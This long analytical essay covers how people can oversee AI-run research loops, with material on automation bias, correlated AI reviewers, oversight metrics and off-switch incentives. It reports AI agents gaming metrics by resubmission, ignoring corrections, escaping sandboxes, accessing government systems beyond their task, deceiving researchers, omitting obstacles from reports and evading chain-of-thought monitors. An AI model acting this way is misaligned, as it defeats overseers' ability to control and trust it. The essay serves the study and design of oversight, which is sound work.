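People investigate a metric when its results disappoint them, but hacking a metric usually improves the results. Slow progress prompted the audit of SWE-bench Verified, and the O'Reilly engineer found the linter fault only after the improvements had stopped. The SWE-bench Verified audit also looked mainly at tasks that a model had failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work but not the tests an agent would exploit, which accept bad work.

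### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, leads people to follow the machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Experiments show that the first kind can be severe even among professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

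Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group, whose recommendations had errors planted in three cases, scored 73%, while the group with no planted errors scored 85%. Part of that gap may come from the first group losing good advice in those three cases, as well as from following bad advice.

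Both experiments tested single decisions, as did Yu and colleagues' study of people reviewing agents' code. A radiologist has the image in front of her, and the suggestion about it is either right or wrong. A metric is harder to review because each score may be correct. The hospital's software could find exactly as many cancers as its score indicates and still miss the fast-growing ones. To notice this, a supervisor has to compare the pattern of results with a goal that may exist only in her head.

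There is much less evidence about this kind of review, and most of it comes from individual cases such as Arcadia's runs and the benchmark audits. These cases suggest that the second kind of mistake matters more here, because a rising score looks like success and triggers no alarm. However, AI researchers know that metrics can mislead, so they might be more suspicious of a score than a doctor is of a recommendation. Until somebody tests supervisors on metrics directly, any estimate of the size of the effect is a guess.

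### Reviewers with the same blind spots

One remedy is to have another AI review the work. As with OpenAI's security controls, much depends on whether the reviewer and the agent fail independently. Suppose an agent checks its own work and misses a share *p* of the flaws, and a second reviewer misses the same share. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

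If two supervisors each miss 20% of a metric's flaws, 4% of the flaws get past both when their misses are independent, 12% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1.

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewer and the agent were copies of the same model. Giving the reviewer only the PDF kept it from adopting the agent's reasoning, but the two still shared their training. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, a Claude model monitored other Claude models for cheating. Luo and colleagues used a Google classifier, whereas The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with an OpenAI model. Using models from different companies probably makes shared mistakes less likely, but such models learn from much of the same text, and nobody measured the overlap.

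A supervisor could test reviewers by planting known flaws in some finished work and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If some of the work has no flaws, the test would also show whether a reviewer rejects everything. A script that counts duplicate submissions or checks whether the scoring file has changed may be crude, but it has an advantage over reviewers because an agent's persuasive explanation has no effect on it.

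Reviewers also need a way to act on their findings. In the shadow studies by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the problems, but the agents decided how to respond. A report sent directly to the supervisor, with the most serious fault first, would have been more useful than another round of caveats.

### A map of 103 papers

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built another aid for supervisors, a set of charts meant to show at a glance the work of AI systems that produce more papers than anyone can read. They tried the charts on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours.

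One chart maps the papers, placing those on similar subjects close together and colouring each by its review score. Others show which weaknesses tend to occur together, how the system's topics change, and which fields get better reviews. The last chart, meant to pick out papers for an expert to read, plots each paper's novelty against its "impact" and highlights those that are high on both.

The program measures a paper's novelty by how rare its keywords are. For each keyword, it divides 1 by the number of times the keyword appears in the collection, then averages the results. A paper whose three keywords appear 1, 2 and 10 times gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53. A paper with an original idea would often score well, but so would one that gives an ordinary idea an unusual name.

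The impact score is the paper's review score, and the reviews also came from an AI. Pal and Mueller took them from PaperReview.ai, the website of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was the most lenient of the tools Kirgis and colleagues used. About three quarters of the 103 papers scored between 5 and 6, which the charts label "acceptable". The papers might have been decent, or the reviewer might rarely give low scores.

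So the charts' errors are not independent of the reviewer's. This affects even the most useful-sounding findings. For example, Pal and Mueller found that low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods. But the same AI review gave both the low score and the complaint, so the pattern mostly reflects how the reviewer grades. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the AI reviews could compound, and that experts have not yet evaluated the tool.

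The general idea could still work with better inputs. A map based on execution logs, which Pal and Mueller hope to add, could show a supervisor that a worker had submitted ten nearly identical experiments. Charts like this would have helped with Arcadia's first run, where the relevant facts were all in the record but nobody had arranged them so a person could see them.

### Measuring the oversight itself

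A company can also measure how well its supervision works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines **oversight demand** as the amount of oversight that AI research and development needs. **Oversight capacity** is the ability to provide it, including people's expertise, time and monitoring tools. The **oversight gap** is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. A company with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap, because it may skip checks to save time or money.

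AI could narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor agents in ways that employees would not accept. Automation may also free researchers to do more checking. But agents also produce more work to check, and a company may employ fewer people to check it.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking these changes, and three of them deal directly with missed problems. In a red-teaming experiment, a company instructs an AI to sabotage research in a realistic but isolated copy of its systems, then records how often its usual checks catch the sabotage. In a retrospective, the company examines a random sample of AI-generated work and records the defects, how carefully people had reviewed each item, and when each defect was found. The third metric counts real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research, for instance by manipulating an evaluation.

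The incident count includes only the incidents that monitors catch. Suppose agents try to manipulate evaluations 100 times in one year and the monitors catch 20 attempts. The next year the agents try 50 times, but better monitors catch 40. The reported count doubles even though the number of attempts has halved. A company that wanted a good record could also lower its count by monitoring less carefully.

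Retrospectives have a similar weakness, because they include only the defects someone eventually finds. Chan and colleagues point out that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI ones. If so, AI work would appear to have fewer defects than it does. Random sampling at least prevents the agent from choosing what people inspect.

Red-teaming is the most independent of the three, because the testers know what they planted without relying on a monitor. It also helps interpret the incident count. If tests show that the monitors caught 20% of planted attempts in the first year and 80% in the second, dividing the incident counts of 20 and 40 by those shares gives the true numbers, 100 and 50. The correction works only if planted attempts are as hard to detect as real ones. They may be easier to detect, since an agent told to sabotage research may be more obvious than one that does it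 for its own reasons.

Chan and colleagues designed the test for sabotage, but much of what Arcadia's supervisors missed was more ordinary. One metric was saturated from the start, and another was so noisy that resubmitting could improve the score. A company could plant faults like these too. It would give supervisors several working loops, break the metric in some without saying which, and record how many noticed, how long they took, and how often they flagged a metric that was fine.

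## Deciding when to intervene, and whether the intervention works

Checking for faults takes time, so a supervisor who checks too often loses the time that the AI-run loop was supposed to save. But if she waits too long, the agents may spend days improving a metric that no longer measures anything meaningful.

### How often to check

Suppose she checks the loop after every *n* experiments. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *r* the chance that the loop goes wrong at each experiment, and *w* the loss from each wasted experiment.

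1. One check covers *n* experiments, so checking costs *c*/*n* per experiment.
2. When the loop goes wrong, it does so about halfway between two checks on average. It then wastes about *n*/2 experiments before she stops it.
3. This happens with probability *r* at each experiment, so the expected waste is *rwn*/2 per experiment.
4. The total cost is *c*/*n* + *rwn*/2. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second, and the total is smallest when the two are equal.

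Setting them equal gives

*n* = √(2*c* / (*rw*))

Suppose a check takes $30 worth of her time (half an hour), a wasted experiment costs $1 in computing, and the loop has a 1% chance of going wrong at each experiment. Then *n* is √6,000, or about 77. At autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour, she would check about every six and a half hours. Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often to save the progress of a long calculation.

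She doesn't need precise numbers, because checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25%. If *r* were really 4%, she should check twice as often. The formula is also an approximation that works best when most intervals contain no fault. Here, the loop has a 54% chance of going wrong within 77 experiments. An exact calculation puts the best interval at about 110, and checking every 77 instead raises the total cost by about 4%.

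Cheap checks should run much more often. If a script costs one cent to run, the formula gives an interval of 1.4 experiments, so she might as well run it every time. A script comparing the code that ran with the code the agent had saved would have caught the O'Reilly engineer's linter fault almost immediately.

The rule fails when harm is irreversible. Suppose one experiment in 10,000 deletes a customer database, which costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per experiment, and checking afterwards can't recover any of it. The supervisor needs to block the action or approve it beforehand.

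Checking more often also fails when the check can't detect the fault. Someone who only looks at whether the score is rising will miss a misleading metric every time, so more frequent checks only add work.

### When to stop optimising

A supervisor may know from the start that her metric is imperfect. Optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later, so she could try to stop before the harm begins. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when it is safe to continue optimising.

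A walker wants to get as far north as possible, but her compass may be off by up to 30° either way. In open country she walks where the compass points, which always takes her at least partly north. Then she reaches a fence and has to follow it. If the fence runs within 60° of the compass's north, she won't be going south, even if the compass is off by the full 30°. Beyond 60°, she might be walking south while the compass shows her making progress.

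In Karwowski and colleagues' model, the compass is the proxy and the fence is a limit on what the agent can do. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Both the proxy and the true reward then have a direction in which they rise fastest, and θ is the largest angle that could separate the two directions. The agent should stop when

gain in proxy / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × fastest possible rate of gain

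For the walker, θ is 30° and its sine is 0.5, so she should stop when following the fence takes her towards the compass's north less than half as fast as walking straight towards it across open country would.

Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 tests. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule protects against the worst true reward that the angle allows, so it ends many runs that would have kept improving.

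To use early stopping, the supervisor must know an upper limit for the angle θ. If her limit is too high, she is safe but stops too soon. If it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a slower, more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

This would be hard to do for an AI-run loop that edits code, because there is no obvious way to measure the angle between five-minute validation loss and Karpathy's idea of a good recipe. A cruder method is to run a held-out test and stop when its score no longer improves, but this works only if the supervisor runs the test sparingly.

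### Five minutes of advice

An intervention can also send a loop in a better direction. Prolific, which recruits people to take part in research and evaluate AI systems, describes an example in *When does autoresearch need a human?* A researcher gave an agent one short prompt after a disappointing run.

The task was to improve SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chatbot, with direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers to favour the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 had judged which answers were better. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the chatbot towards GPT-4's choice. Before this training, the chatbot scores 0.500 by definition, because it hasn't shifted either way.

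Claude Opus 4.7 ran the loop for about eight hours. Five of the 50 experiments failed before they started, and the other 45 adjusted things like the learning rate and the training formula. Experiment 18 scored 0.508, the only result above 0.500. When the agent tried to return to that approach in experiment 29, the result scored 0.454. The loop kept or rejected each change after a single run, so it had probably built on a lucky score. Its final recipe scored 0.492, which was slightly worse than the original chatbot by the loop's own metric.

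After experiment 10, the agent noted that it might try LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. It never did in the remaining 40 experiments.

The researcher then opened an ordinary Claude Code session with the same model, gave it the results, and asked it to review them and propose something new. Claude suggested LoRA and removed training pairs in which the two answers had similar ratings. The resulting chatbot scored 0.628. Claude then doubled the size of the LoRA add-on, and the score rose to 0.648. This took about five minutes of the researcher's time.

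Next, 305 people compared answers from five versions of the chatbot without knowing which version had produced each one. They made 1,507 comparisons across 50 prompts. Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* gives the full results.

| Version | Score on the metric | Wins against the untrained version | Strength in the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 | – | 0.81 |
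| Default training | 0.464 | 52.7% | 0.86 |
| Loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% | 1.04 |
| LoRA, smaller add-on | 0.628 | 66.4% | 1.17 |
| LoRA, larger add-on | 0.648 | 59.7% | 1.11 |

The win rates leave out ties, and the ranking combines all ten pairings. People preferred the smaller add-on overall, although the larger one had a higher score. Prolific thinks the larger add-on copied GPT-4's bias toward long, structured answers too closely. For example, when someone asked for a haiku about autumn, the top-scoring version kept repeating the same few lines. All three people who judged that pair preferred the poem from the loop's own recipe.

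The explanation is plausible, but the ranking it explains is uncertain. In direct comparisons, the larger add-on won 52.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.2% to 60.9%, so either version could be better. Prolific's report nevertheless calls the two "statistically separable". It also emphasizes a correlation of 0.80 between the metric and people's ranking of the four trained versions. With only four versions, a random order would match at least that well one time in six.

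A bigger problem with the argument for intervening is that neither LoRA version clearly beat the loop's final recipe. The smaller version won 51.2% of its direct comparisons with that recipe and the larger one 46.4%, and chance could explain both results. The researcher's prompt led to a much higher score on the metric, but it is less clear that people liked the resulting chatbot more than the one the loop had produced alone.

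Prolific ran the loop only once, with one small model, and didn't test which part of the intervention mattered. The new session may have helped because it involved looking at all the results together. If so, a prompt scheduled every 20 experiments might do just as well without a person, which Prolific suggests testing. The company sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in finding that human judgement helps.

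A supervisor could have spotted the trouble much sooner. After five experiments, the best score was 0.464, which was worse than doing nothing. A simple alert for any loop that hadn't yet beaten its starting point would have reached her within about an hour.

### An alarm when progress falters

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago have built an advisor for a self-driving laboratory, where AI guides the choice of experiments. The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* explains that the advisor analyses results as they arrive. If performance declines, it prompts the researchers to consider changing the strategy or refining the range of designs, but people make the final decision. The idea came from software that helps investors trade stocks.

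The team used the advisor in a laboratory called Polybot to design a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The best material performed 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique, and the team identified two factors behind the improvement. The university does not compare the polymer with what Polybot would have made without the advisor, so it is hard to know how much the researchers' decisions contributed.

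An alert like this saves people from watching a screen where little happens, which Bainbridge found they do badly. But it responds only to a fall in performance. It would probably have called someone during Prolific's run, but not during Arcadia's first run, when the best score climbed steadily despite the cheating. So supervisors would still need some checks at fixed or random times.

### How people interrupt Claude Code

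Many users of Claude Code supervise it by letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the stretch of work Claude does before it stops or a user interrupts it.

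Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work, rather than giving up oversight. This is reasonable, but someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise anyway once people stopped approving each action. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

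The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists some fairly mundane reasons for interrupting Claude. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. These stops are useful if Claude recognises when it is unsure, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

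Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because Claude had improved or because they were paying less attention, so a company that tracks interventions also needs to track the quality of the work.

People seem to use their attention better when judging a plan than when judging a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Plans may deserve rejection more often, so these rates alone don't prove that people approve prompts carelessly.

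A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, an automatic check on each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

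Anthropic was testing a product it was about to make the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a company's live systems. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Even so, the gap is very large, and approving individual commands looks like a poor use of a supervisor's time. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to live systems could have serious consequences.

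Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would have to approve about eight of every 1,000 actions, provided software can identify the irreversible ones. Claude made these estimates, often without seeing what happened afterwards, so a company would need to check them against its own systems.

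Expertise helps when a person steps in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those led by novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

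By the looser measure of at least partial success, people with intermediate knowledge did about as well as experts. This is encouraging, because a supervisor may need only a working knowledge of the subject to rescue a session. But Claude judged both the users' expertise and their results from the transcripts. The analysis also excluded sessions in which agents worked without a person present, so the finding may not apply to a loop that runs overnight.

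### Why an agent might not accept correction

The workers in Arcadia's third run went back to resubmitting after every correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to explain why a system might have no reason to accept correction.

A robot is considering an action, but isn't sure how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once and disable its off switch so that she can't stop it. It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for her. Its incentive to wait is

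Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is the value of the action to her, π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and E is the expected value. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the best alternative.

Suppose, in made-up numbers, that the action is worth either 10 or −10.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she is always right | Value of waiting if she is right 90% of the time |
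|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human is always right, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, because she stops it only when the action would do harm. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, and disappears at 100% confidence. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain does better by disabling the off switch. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the probability that she judges correctly is higher than the robot's confidence that the action is good.

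A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Refusing to defer is dangerous when the robot is certain about its goal but wrong. An agent that treats its metric as everything its supervisor wants is in this position, because it learns nothing new about the goal when she corrects it.

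Making the robot less certain gives it a reason to accept correction, but too much uncertainty makes it useless, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. This problem gets worse as the number of actions it can choose from grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance the robot's willingness to accept correction against its usefulness.

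The model covers a single decision, and the robot can learn about the goal only from what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Language-model agents also differ from this robot because their response to correction depends on their training and instructions. Designers can use the game to identify an incentive they should avoid creating, but they can't use it to predict how often Claude will ignore a comment.

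If the agents are chasing a score, a supervisor should replace their original instruction instead of adding comments, and keep the control that stops the loop where they can't reach it.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The attack on Hugging Face had happened the month before.

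An earlier incident took even longer to come to light. According to Australia's prime minister, an OpenAI agent was researching government health spending on 18 June when it ran into obstacles. It logged into a Medicare statistics service and then gained access to three more government systems. The service holds combined figures, while people's individual claims are stored in separate systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* says Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident. If the company had recognised the problem in June, it might have tightened its agents' internet access before July, though it is unclear when OpenAI found out.

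In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September.

Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred internet access.

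The test results were a better reason to resume than the end of a fixed waiting period, because the tests exposed faults that OpenAI could fix. But OpenAI both ran the tests and decided when the results were good enough. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder one.

Outside reviewers have found further weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

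A correction can fail to take effect, as happened with a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a data compression tool that Bun and many other programs use. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version at the time. Programs that relied on the released version therefore stayed vulnerable for months afterward.

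### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI intervened earlier with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar report in The New York Times. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model fell short in staying within its task, getting authorisation and communicating with the user.

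In this case, the tests stopped the model before customers could use it. But blocking a release gives no protection during training and testing, when the July and September escapes happened.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's safety report, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show whether it is better than the one the company cancelled.

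It also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise a test. Similar scores are less reassuring as a result, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become more misleading and the problem gets harder as models improve.

The omitted obstacles matter because agents often go wrong after meeting one, which is how the Australian incident began. In cybersecurity trials at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set, and UA.News reports that some agents responded to obstacles by looking for ways around the limits. A supervisor who knew an agent was stuck could step in before it tried this, but she can't rely on the agent to report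 it. Software could instead alert her whenever the logs contain repeated errors or refused requests.
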